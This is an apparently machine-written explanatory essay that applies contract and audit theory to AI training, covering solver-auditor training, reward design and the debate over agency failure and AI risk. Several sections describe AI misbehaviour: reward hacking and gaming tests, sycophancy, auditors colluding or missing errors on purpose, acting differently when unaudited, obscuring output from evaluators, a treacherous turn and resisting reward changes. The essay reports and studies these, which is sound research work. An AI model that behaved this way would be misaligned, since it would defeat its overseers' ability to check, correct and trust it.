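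Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, use this kind of reasoning to calculate how close long relationships can come to full efficiency. A good review covers about 1/(1 − δ) periods, where δ is the weight the parties put on the next period relative to the present one, and 1 − δ measures their impatience. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare contracts in which the agent sees every performance signal with contracts in which only the principal does.

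If the agent has only a few possible actions, the loss with full feedback is proportional to √(1 − δ). Hiding the signals reduces this loss by at most a factor of about √(ln(1/(1 − δ))), apart from a constant. This factor is 2.1 when δ is 0.99 and only 3.0 when δ is 0.9999. If the parties can vary the work and the rewards smoothly, the loss is proportional to 1 − δ with or without feedback. In the smooth principal-agent models studied, hiding the signals doesn't change the constant of proportionality either.

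Feedback reduces efficiency so little because the principal can also motivate the agent by slightly raising or lowering its future payoff after each signal. In a smooth relationship, a small transfer of future value between the two wastes almost nothing. Pooling signals from many periods gives her more accurate evidence but requires larger rewards and punishments, which are more wasteful. An earlier version of the paper, *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (2024), shows that with smooth payoffs the loss from reviews is still of order √(1 − δ), so frequent small adjustments do better.

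These findings apply when the parties are very patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn that the rates can be misleading when δ is far from 1, and their own earlier work found large gains from secrecy in some such cases. The gains are also large when the agent works for many periods but receives its whole reward at the end, as in a 1987 model by Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In that model, a principal who hides the results from the agent can come close to the first-best with a single review. If the agent sees the results during the work, the best contract is linear in the number of good results, and the principal's profit stays below the first-best however long the work lasts.

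### Paying for the data

Suppose that checks are no longer free and each machine the owner checks costs her 0.01. Under the contract with a lenient pass mark, she does best to check eight machines, and her total loss, including the cost of the checks, is about 0.12. Under the steady contract she should check eleven, for a total loss of 0.22. If the price of a check falls to 0.001, the best number rises to 16 under the lenient contract and 35 under the steady one. The loss under the lenient contract falls so fast as she checks more machines that a lower price soon gives her little reason to add more.

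A principal may also be able to choose what kind of evidence to collect. Frick and colleagues describe a model by George Georgiadis and Balázs Szentes (2020) in which the principal watches a noisy record of performance, pays for every moment she watches, and decides when to stop. Under certain conditions on the agent's utility, she does best to watch until she reaches one of two verdicts, then pay a base wage, plus a bonus if the verdict is favourable. This two-level wage is exactly optimal even without a large amount of data. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018), the principal instead chooses how to sort possible performances into a finite number of grades, each with its own wage.

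*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) studies an agent that earns a fixed wage and works to keep its job. The principal chooses what to monitor over time and pays for the information. She could look for strong evidence of malpractice that justifies immediate dismissal, or for weak signs that lead to suspension only when many accumulate. If she wants the agent to exert effort for as long as it is employed, she does best with monitoring that produces bad news at random moments.

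More information can even make a contract worse. Zhu (2019) studies long relationships in which only the principal sees the signals. He argues that adding a signal with little statistical power but a strong effect on incentives can make a contract that worked well unworkable, and that under the best contract still available, the agent never exerts effort. This is consistent with the informativeness principle, which assumes that both sides can see the signal and write a contract on it.

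## If penalties deter misconduct, why keep auditing?

Every check in the previous section costs the principal something, but threatening a penalty costs her nothing until she has to impose it. She might therefore hope that a harsher penalty for misconduct would let her skip most of her audits (checks that reveal what the agent did).

### Fewer checks, heavier penalties

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time. If an offence brings a gain of G and the offender loses f with probability p, a risk-neutral person offends when G is more than pf.

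A risk-neutral offender responds only to the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the fine, f. Suppose careless work saves the repairman 1 unit and a check costs the owner 1. Checking one job in five and fining him 5 is just enough to deter him, and costs her 0.2 per job. Checking one job in fifty and fining him 50 has the same effect and costs her 0.02. Becker concludes that with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is to make detection as rare as possible and raise the penalty to match. The case for this policy is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a rare, heavy penalty then deters them more than a frequent, light one with the same average. Mirrlees's argument about extreme penalties uses similar reasoning.

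The argument fails for people who like risk, and Becker suspects that many offenders do. He cites early estimates from American states in which the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the punishment did. If offenders like risk, the best policy keeps both the probability of conviction and the punishment at moderate levels. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh. In a later lecture, Becker adds that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people.

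In practice, the probability of punishment depends on the choices of jurors and other people, but in most of Becker's analysis the state sets it directly.

### When the auditor has a choice

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor its own costs and rewards. In its model, a solver answers a prompt and an auditor decides whether to have the answer checked. Both are AI models in training, but the underlying "inspection game" is decades old and applies equally well to a repairman and an inspector.

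The solver gains Ω by misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive answer that is wrong. If an audit catches it, its reward falls by D, the reward gap. The auditor pays A for every audit, earns C if it catches misbehaviour, and loses a further F if the answer was fine. Let Ω = 1, D = 5, C = 4, A = 1 and F = 1. Measured against a well-behaved solver and no audit, the payoffs are:

| | Audit | No audit |
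|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves well | Solver 0, auditor −2 | Solver 0, auditor 0 |
| Solver misbehaves | Solver −4, auditor 3 | Solver 1, auditor 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor never audits, the solver misbehaves, and the auditor would earn 3 by auditing. If the auditor always audits, the solver behaves well, and the auditor loses 2 on every audit. In equilibrium both must therefore randomise, and each will do so only if its two options are equally good.

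Let p be the probability of an audit and g the probability that the solver behaves well. Misbehaving brings the solver Ω − pD more than behaving well, so it is indifferent when

p = Ω/D = 1/5.

An audit brings the auditor (1 − g)C − gF − A on average, so the auditor is indifferent when

g = (C − A)/(C + F) = 3/5.

The auditor checks 20% of answers, and the solver behaves well 60% of the time. The reward gap D appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Doubling D from 5 to 10 halves the audit rate to 10%, but the solver still behaves well 60% of the time, because the auditor cuts back until misbehaving is as attractive as before. To change the solver's behaviour, the principal has to change the auditor's payoffs.

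| Change from the starting values | Audit rate | Good behaviour | Uncaught misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Reward gap of 10 instead of 5 | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| Catch reward of 9 instead of 4 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Audit cost of 0.2 and no false-alarm cost | 20% | 95% | 4% |

The larger penalty actually increases the amount of misbehaviour that nobody catches.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew the same conclusion about criminals and the police. A heavier penalty leaves crime unchanged at equilibrium and reduces enforcement, so a government that wants less crime has to change what the police gain from enforcing the law. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found that the result also holds when each side is uncertain about the other and, in a separate model, when there are more strategies.

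*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls this result misleading, especially for tax evasion, partly because the payoffs depend on one another. They could be linked if a tax authority keeps the fines it collects, since a heavier fine then also makes an audit more rewarding. In the earlier example, if doubling the reward gap to 10 also raised the catch reward to 9, good behaviour would rise to 80%.

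Agarwal and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments that only partly support the theory. Heavier punishment does reduce inspection, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts.

### Committing to an audit rate

The penalty has no effect in the inspection game because the principal stops auditing when it is no longer worthwhile. If she could commit to auditing slightly more than 20% of answers, whatever she expected to find, the solver would always behave well. With a reward gap of 10, she would need to audit only slightly more than 10%, so Becker's trade-off would hold again. But she would be paying for audits that never find anything, and would be tempted to stop.

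In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) derive the best audit policy a principal can commit to when it pays people according to what they claim about themselves, as a benefits agency does. The truth about an applicant is a hidden type, but the applicant chooses whether to lie about it. The principal announces an audit probability for each possible claim. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. If the policy has several equilibria, Das and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the one worst for the principal.

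They show that applicants tell the truth if they are entitled to more than a threshold, which is the highest payoff from any false claim after subtracting its expected penalty. Those entitled to less make the false claim that yields this payoff. The principal can therefore get as close as she likes to the best policy by comparing a short list of candidate policies, whose number grows with the square of the number of types.

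In their two-type example, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. An audit costs 1, and a false claim to 2 carries a penalty of 4. The principal values a correct payment at 3 for the first group and 4 for the second, and places no value on paying a false claim. If she audits claims to 2 with probability p, an applicant entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so telling the truth is better once p is above 1/4. Her payoff per applicant is p below that threshold and 2 − p/2 above it, so it jumps from about 0.25 to about 1.875 as p passes 1/4. At exactly 1/4, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent and may all lie, so she should audit slightly more often than that.

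Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty never hurts the principal in this model. She can raise the penalty and lower the audit probability in proportion, which leaves every applicant's choice unchanged and saves on audits. In the example, doubling the penalty to 8 halves the threshold and raises her payoff to about 1.94. No penalty could raise it above 2, her payoff if everyone told the truth without any audits. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from auditing often enough to make the original penalty work.

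A fixed audit budget must be large enough to deter lying even when many applicants lie. With 100 applicants and the original penalty, an honest population makes 50 claims of 2, so auditing a quarter of them takes about 13 audits. But if everyone claimed 2, those 13 audits would cover only 13% of the claims, and applicants would gain by lying. To rule this out, the principal needs the capacity for more than 25 audits, even though she will use only about half of it if everyone is honest.

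The best policy may also tolerate some lying. In simulations with three types, Das and colleagues find that when most applicants are entitled to the highest payment, the principal does better by letting everyone claim it than by paying for enough audits to deter the rest from lying.

For AI training, Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to commit to auditing that doesn't depend on the auditor's willingness to audit. The auditor flags suspicious answers from the solver. A separate judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest, and neither the solver nor the auditor knows which answers are in that random share. If the share is 5% and the judge is always right, a reward gap above 20 deters misbehaviour worth 1 even if the auditor never flags anything. The random review also exposes an auditor that is colluding with the solver or deliberately missing errors.

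They compare this to the economist David Rahman's suggestion of keeping a monitor honest by occasionally planting violations for it to find. With the starting values above, auditing would be worthwhile only if at least 40% of answers contained a fault. Raising the reward for catching a fault from 4 to 39 would lower this to 5%, so planting faults works best when the rewards for finding them are large.

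### Changing the rewards during training

The inspection game's equilibrium is also a poor guide to what two models will learn. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it isn't generally stable and that learning can cycle around it. But models in training change their behaviour gradually, so a developer can adjust the rewards before either model has fully adapted to the old ones. She aims to keep the pair near the outcome she wants, where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to intervene.

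They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for writing code. The solver receives a programming problem and either submits a Python program or abstains. The auditor sees the problem and the program, and either abstains or writes a single test that should fail if the program has a bug. The benchmark's own tests then show whether the program was correct.

A controller chooses the rewards for both models from eight profiles, some harsher on the solver's errors and others more generous to the auditor. After each round of training, it scores the pair on held-out problems. A correct program counts 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. The controller favours profiles that have recently scored well but keeps trying the others. Training ran for 80 rounds, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the result with three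 baselines:

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

This is a 52% reduction in the rate of wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations, compared with the best baseline. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, the rate was 56.75%, against 84% for the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1, a 32% reduction.

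Much of the improvement came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, 85% of its programs failed, about the same as the original model's error rate. But it had chosen well which problems to skip, since 99% of its forced attempts at those problems failed. On LiveCodeBench, this caution also led it to solve fewer problems overall than the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1, and to score lower than the untrained model on the principal's own measure.

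A low error rate alone therefore proves little. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It learned to abstain 97.5% of the time, which cut its error rate on the held-out problems to 1%.

The run with fixed default rewards shows that an auditor can stop auditing when it no longer gains from it. By round 46 the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with fewer errors to catch. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the final solver's samples on held-out problems were still wrong programs. The reward table suggests another reason. Abstaining on a faulty program carried no penalty, while a test that missed the bug carried a penalty of 0.15 and an invalid test a penalty of 2. An auditor that often wrote bad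 tests would learn to abstain even when there were plenty of errors to find.

It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Varying the rewards may have helped as much as choosing them carefully. The main comparison used one training run per method, a 7-billion-parameter model, and programs that a computer can test. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that most realistic tasks are more complicated and don't provide such clean feedback.

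### When audits make mistakes

Suppose an audit detects 80% of bad work but also wrongly flags 20% of good work. Misbehaving then raises an audited agent's chance of a penalty by only 60 percentage points. To offset a gain of 1 with a penalty of 5, the principal has to audit a third of all jobs, instead of the fifth that would be enough if audits made no errors. One well-done job in fifteen ends in a penalty, so an honest agent loses 1/3 per job on average.

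Replacing audits with larger penalties doesn't reduce this average. If t is the share of bad work that an audit detects and w the share of good work it wrongly condemns, the penalty D and audit rate p must satisfy pD(t − w) = Ω. An honest agent's average loss is then

pDw = Ωw/(t − w),

which doesn't depend on how the principal divides deterrence between p and D. A penalty of 50 would fall on one good job in 150, with the same average loss but far more risk. More accurate audits would help much more. If they detected 95% of bad work and condemned 5% of good work, the average loss would fall to about 0.06. Becker's substitution is safer here than it was when a faulty sensor could trigger the penalty without any audit, because in that case fewer audits did nothing to prevent the errors.

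The judge's mistakes affect the auditor's incentives too. In the noisy version of Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor earns its catch reward whenever the judge condemns an answer, rightly or wrongly. If the judge wrongly condemns one good answer in five, a catch reward above 9 makes auditing profitable even when every answer is good. With the other payoffs unchanged, the solver then always behaves well, the auditor checks everything, and a fifth of the good answers receive a penalty. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits to future work.

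### Does a model experience a penalty as a person does?

A penalty can deter a person who has only read about it. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" more narrowly for a model in training, to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to reason about rewards. Likewise, the gain Ω from misbehaving stands for the pressure towards plausible answers that earlier training may have created.

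Under this definition, a penalty has to occur during training to have any effect. Suppose an audit catches one bad answer in 10,000 and the solver gives 5,000 bad answers in training. The solver then has about a 61% chance of never receiving the penalty, and if it never does, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Becker's policy of rare, severe punishment could therefore fail completely, even though the expected penalty looks large enough.

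Even when the penalty occurs, increasing it may not make it more effective. The training method in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment samples eight answers to a prompt and rescales their rewards according to how much they vary within the group. If one answer draws a penalty and the other seven earn equal rewards, the penalised answer gets practically the same rescaled score whether the penalty was 1 or 1,000. Catching more of the bad answers would correct the model more often, which a heavier penalty can't do in this case.

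The penalty also stops when training does. A repairman who learns that the owner no longer checks his work can start cutting corners the same day, but a model with fixed parameters keeps the habits it learned in training, unless it also learned to behave differently when it expects no audit.

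## Can a training reward be analysed as a contract?

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. As with a contract, the developer chooses the scoring rule in advance, and the scores can depend only on what she measures. The comparison goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which likens the developer's problem to that of a principal writing a contract.

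| Contract theory | Training |
|---|---|
| Principal | The designer who chooses the reward |
| Agent | The model in training |
| Action | The model's policy, or what it does under that policy |
| Signal | A measured outcome, such as a test result or a rater's preference |
| Contract | The reward function, which gives each measured outcome a number |
| Cost of effort | None, unless training penalises long answers or large changes to the model |
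| Outside option | None, because the model can't refuse |

The designer sets the reward during training, so she is the principal here. For a deployed system, it may be unclear who the principal is. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that developers, platforms and advertisers can act as "shadow principals" whose interests shape an agent that supposedly works for its user.

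### Which parts of the theory drop out?

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. This also holds when training keeps a language model close to its original version, as it usually does to preserve fluency. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard formula for the resulting model:

ρ(y) = ρ₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

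Here ρ₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, β is the strength of the pull towards the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so the probabilities stay the same.

In the running example, rewards of 0, 0 and 3 would therefore train the same behaviour as rewards of −100, −100 and −97. A floor on rewards doesn't constrain a designer who can add a constant to all of them. She also gives up nothing when the reward is higher, so the limited-liability rent has no counterpart in training. The constant has to be the same for every complete attempt. If she adds it at each step of a game, the model can get more reward by making the game last longer.

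Risk aversion is also largely irrelevant. Standard training maximises average reward, so the designer doesn't have to compensate the model for a score that varies with luck. Random errors in the score that average zero under every policy don't change which policy is best, but they slow training because the algorithm needs more attempts to find it.

No training reward can favour one of two policies that produce every signal equally often, a limit that carries over in full from contract theory. For example, if the reward depends only on whether a program passes a fixed set of tests, a program that solves the problem earns the same as one that merely stores the expected answers.

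### What if the reward equalled the designer's value?

If the designer could measure everything she cares about and set the reward equal to its value to her, the policy with the highest expected reward would be the first-best one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this is equivalent to selling the firm to the agent. The usual obstacles to a sale don't apply, because a model in training needs no savings and training doesn't penalise risk.

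This argument concerns the best policy under a reward, which training may not find. The algorithm learns only from the attempts the model makes, so it can settle on a mediocre strategy if the model never tries a better one.

A trained model also need not pursue its reward once it is deployed, because a reward can select behaviour during training without becoming the model's aim. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that designers could choose reward functions that prevent shirking, making monitoring unnecessary. But they also write of AI agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one of their examples, researchers fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it also started suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do.

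The pull towards the original model complicates the argument further. Wang and colleagues treat reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader first picks a reward and the follower, a language model, responds according to the formula above. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

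| Reward for slanted and neutral answers | Chance of a neutral answer | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the true values) | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

Exaggerating the difference gives the user a better result because the follower's objective penalises distance from the original model, while the user's utility does not. This explains the apparent conflict with the first-best argument. The distance, measured by KL divergence, is 0.07 under the true values and 1.00 under the exaggerated ones. If it reflects a real loss, such as less coherent answers, it should count against the user's utility, and the true values then give the higher utility, 1.16 against 0.69. If the distance is only a side effect of the training method, the designer should exaggerate the difference.

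Wang and colleagues limit the exaggeration by requiring rewards to lie between 0 and a ceiling B. They prove that the best reward then gives B to every answer worth more than a threshold and 0 to every answer worth less. A short calculation shows why. Raising the reward for answer y slightly changes average utility at the rate

ρ(y) (U(y) − Ū) / β,

where U(y) is the answer's value and Ū is the current average. It therefore pays to push the reward for every better-than-average answer up to the ceiling and the reward for every worse one down to zero. The threshold is the average utility that the resulting model delivers, which is 1.69 in the example with a ceiling of 3.

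When used to steer models as they generated answers, this method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against each alternative, with GPT-4 as the judge. But it assumes that the estimate of the user's utility is correct, so an answer wrongly estimated to be just above the threshold gets the full reward. The order of moves is also a modelling choice, and Wang and colleagues cite other work in which the language model leads and the reward model follows.

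### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The more basic obstacle is that designers can't write down everything they value. A complete contingent contract would specify the right reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say people rarely write one because they fail to foresee some circumstances, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

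Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that rewards are faulty for reasons similar to those that make contracts incomplete. When OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game, it rewarded the system for the points the game awards along the course. The system learned to circle the targets and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps between the reward and the designer's goal as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so the designer's task is to find the best incomplete reward.

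In this account, the model starts with no interests of its own. The conflict arises because the designer gives it a reward that differs from what she wants, and training favours whatever scores well on that reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that if a much more capable system could resist changes to its reward, the designer might have to "buy out" the old reward, as a firm does when it renegotiates a contract.

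One suggestion is to reward a model for the wider results of its work. A company that trains a model to label photographs could add rewards for the size of the company's network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, since an offensive label would hurt the company on all three. This brings the reward closer to what the company values, but one label hardly affects advertising revenue, so the model would need an enormous number of trials to learn from that reward.

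People also fill gaps in their contracts by predicting what others would penalise or criticise. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects to be charged, dismissed or criticised if she breaks it. A robot with the same reward and no other guidance will knock the vase over. A fixed rule against disturbing things wouldn't be enough, because knocking over the vase might be justified if the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an aligned system will have to predict what the community around it would condemn and treat that condemnation as a penalty.

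A language model trained on human writing can often make that prediction, but the prediction may not affect its behaviour when the reward for boxes favours a different action.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when a principal can measure only part of a job, tying pay more closely to that part can make the agent do the whole job worse. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

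Their starkest case is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done without any care is worthless to her. Suppose the contractor is happy to work for 10 hours and doesn't mind how he divides them. He will divide them as she asks if he is paid a fixed wage. If the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on care and the hours spent on speed, she asks for 5 of each and gets a value of 5. But if she adds even a tiny bonus for finishing on time, he spends every hour on speed and the job is worth nothing to her. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

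This depends on his willingness to do some work without a bonus. It also assumes that an hour on one part costs him the same as an hour on the other. In a less extreme case, Holmström and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the measured part. If the agent is risk-neutral, or if the measurement is exact, it is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values to the principal of measured and unmeasured effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit and a unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the bonus should be 0.5 instead of 1. If the two kinds of effort support each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be above 1.

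The result doesn't require risk aversion, provided that the principal can't observe her own benefit well enough to transfer it to the agent. That makes it more useful for analysing training than most of the theory. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to a self-driving car whose designer can measure speed easily but courtesy to other drivers only poorly, so she may have to reward speed less than she values it.

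Holmström and Milgrom also suggest remedies that don't rely on pay. A principal can give the measurable tasks to one agent and the rest to another, or forbid activities that compete for the agent's attention. For an AI system, forbidding an activity could mean withholding a tool.

### A worked example of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to it. A model divides a fixed amount of effort, which could be computation, among several qualities of its output. The designer values quality i at wᵢ per unit. The evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ, or none if it goes unmeasured. The model acts as if the quality had the weight

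λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ.

The trained system has partly absorbed the designer's values. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far its behaviour follows the reward rather than those values.

A designer might value two qualities of a program equally, at 1 per unit, such as whether it passes its tests and whether other people can maintain it. Each quality equals the square root of the effort the model spends on it. The evaluation measures only the tests, with a reward weight of 1. At λ = 1/2, the weights on the two qualities are 1 and 1/2. The model's best effort levels are proportional to the squares of these weights, so it splits its effort 1 to 1/4, or 80% to 20%. If total effort is 1, total quality is √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34, compared with 2√0.5 ≈ 1.41 for an even split.

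| Reliance on the reward (λ) | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 1% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 29% |

Relying half on the reward does little damage here because the first units of effort on a quality achieve the most. The 20% of effort that goes into maintainability produces 63% as much maintainability as an even split would, and better test results make up for most of the shortfall. The loss grows quickly when the absorbed values have little influence.

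The designer could avoid the loss altogether by setting the reward weight to zero. Both qualities would then have a weight of 1/2, and the model would divide its effort evenly, like the contractor on a fixed wage. Wang and Huang rule this out by assuming that every measured quality earns a positive reward. They also treat λ as given. In practice, a model's good habits come from some kind of training, so a designer who removed the reward might lose them.

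The same model covers qualities that the evaluation measures but weighs wrongly. If raters prefer pleasant answers to accurate ones, the reward will favour sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Suppose the designer values accuracy and pleasantness equally, but the reward gives pleasantness twice the weight of accuracy. At half-reliance, 69% of the effort goes into being pleasant, and the designer loses about 2% of the value.

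### What follows from the axioms?

Wang and Huang start from axioms they consider undeniable: output has several qualities, an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the output has qualities, the model responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. They conclude that any optimised model will neglect what the evaluation doesn't cover.

The axioms alone don't imply this. Suppose the evaluation produces a single score equal to the sum of the two qualities. The score has one dimension and the output has two, so the axioms hold, yet a model that maximises the score divides its effort evenly and reaches the first-best. The proof also needs the assumption that the reward gives no weight to some quality and positive weight to others. With that assumption, the result is sound and describes many real evaluations. The loss comes from leaving something valuable out of the score, which a single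 number doesn't necessarily do.

Wang and Huang's "distortion index" divides a quality's weight in the model's behaviour by its true value. They state that the model over-invests in a measured quality exactly when this ratio is above 1, but over-investment depends on how the ratios for different qualities compare. If the reward weight in the worked example falls from 1 to 1/2 and λ stays at 1/2, the index for the measured quality is 0.75. The model still puts 69% of its effort into that quality, because the index for the unmeasured quality is only 0.5. The index is also harder to calculate than Wang and Huang suggest. A designer can often compute the reward weights from the reward model, but she has to think of the unmeasured qualities herself and estimate λ from how the model behaves when nothing is evaluating it.

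Wang and Huang also consider agents with many tools. They assume that each tool adds a quality to check and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. Coverage therefore falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that. They also claim that the distortion keeps growing, citing a relationship between coverage and distortion that they never prove and that fails in their own model. For a counterexample, suppose every pair of tools matters, the designer can measure five qualities per tool, all qualities are worth the same, all reward weights are 1, and total effort is fixed.

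| Tools | Qualities | Share measured | Value lost at 50% reliance | Value lost at 90% reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1% | 4% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 23% |

The share lost first rises and then falls, because a few measured qualities among thousands can't draw much effort away from the rest. The absolute loss levels off. Their conclusion would hold if the designer raised the weights on the measured qualities to make up for all the missing ones, in which case the lost share would approach 100%.

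Wang and Huang label their most alarming claims as conjectures. They suggest that, above some level of capability, a model will start spending effort on making its output harder to evaluate, and that more capability can then leave the designer worse off. They connect this with Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. They assume that evaluation gets no better, and may get worse, as capability rises. Their argument also relies on the unproved claim that the gain from manipulation overtakes the gain from honest work at a single point. Neither effect appears in the results they prove. In the two-quality example, quadrupling the effort doubles both the actual and the first-best value, so the loss stays at 5%.

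### Do agency models tell us anything about AI risk?

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a catastrophe caused partly by pursuing what is easy to measure. Machine learning helps people pursue goals they can measure, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, much more than goals they can't easily measure, such as helping Bob decide whether he should. Society could gradually come under the control of systems that pursue measurable proxies for what people want. Training could also produce systems that seek influence for themselves.

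The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit the research on principals and agents. Researchers have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions and noisy outcomes, but greater intelligence in the agent isn't one of them. The agents in their models are usually perfectly rational, and still earn only modest rents. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different needs to argue for it.

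Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his story required enormous agency rents. He said it didn't. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich, and people could also become richer while losing their share of influence over the future. The worst losses would come later, if the two sides came into conflict. For example, if an agent buys a gun with her wages and shoots the principal, the harm she does isn't agency rent. On this reading, Hanson's evidence about the size of rents neither contradicts nor supports Christiano's story.

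Carlier and Davidson also question how useful the existing models are for understanding very capable agents. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas many accounts of AI accidents begin with an action that nobody foresaw. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that such a case is easy to model, but that economists have rarely studied it because its conclusion follows so directly from its assumptions.

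Hanson objected in the comments that people can call any theory limited and sensitive to its assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are still useful. That is a fair answer to the general complaint, but it doesn't address the difference between an agent that calculates perfectly and one that has options the principal doesn't know about. The repairman's secret trick, described earlier, cut the owner's profit from 3.5 to 0.8 under the best contract for the actions she knew. Carroll studies this kind of ignorance in his work on robust contracts, so the literature covers it more than Carlier and Davidson suggest. But his guarantees rely on the assumptions that the worst possible outcome is worth zero to the principal and that the reward she shares reflects everything she cares about. A catastrophe outside the measured reward violates both.

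Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why competition between agents wouldn't eliminate their rents. Carlier and Davidson answered that this would take nearly perfect competition. With limited liability, even that may not be enough. In the running example, the owner already makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the repairman still gets 0.5. If a rival offered to work for a bonus of 2.5 instead of 3, he would choose the quick service, and the owner's profit would fall to 2.75. A rival could eliminate the rent only by paying the owner in advance for the job.

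Whether AI systems could earn such rents depends on what they can keep. A training reward is a number that a model can't save or spend. Carlier and Davidson suggest replacing wages with computing power that a deployed system could use for its own purposes. Such a system would also need to keep its gains between tasks, which it can't do if people switch it off after each one.

They add that most agency models rely on courts to enforce contracts, and that courts might be unable to do this against very powerful systems. They expect people to stop using AI systems if that happens, but a commenter replied that people might notice too late, or keep using them because the benefits still seemed larger than the losses. A training reward needs no court, because the developer applies it directly. After training, she can retrain the model, restrict it or shut it down, but only if she finds out what it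 did.

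## What can an AI agent's logs prove about its actions?

People who want to know what an AI agent did can often read its log, a running record that may list the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. In contract theory, a log is a signal, like the running time of the repairman's machine but much more detailed. Could reading the log be as good as seeing the action?

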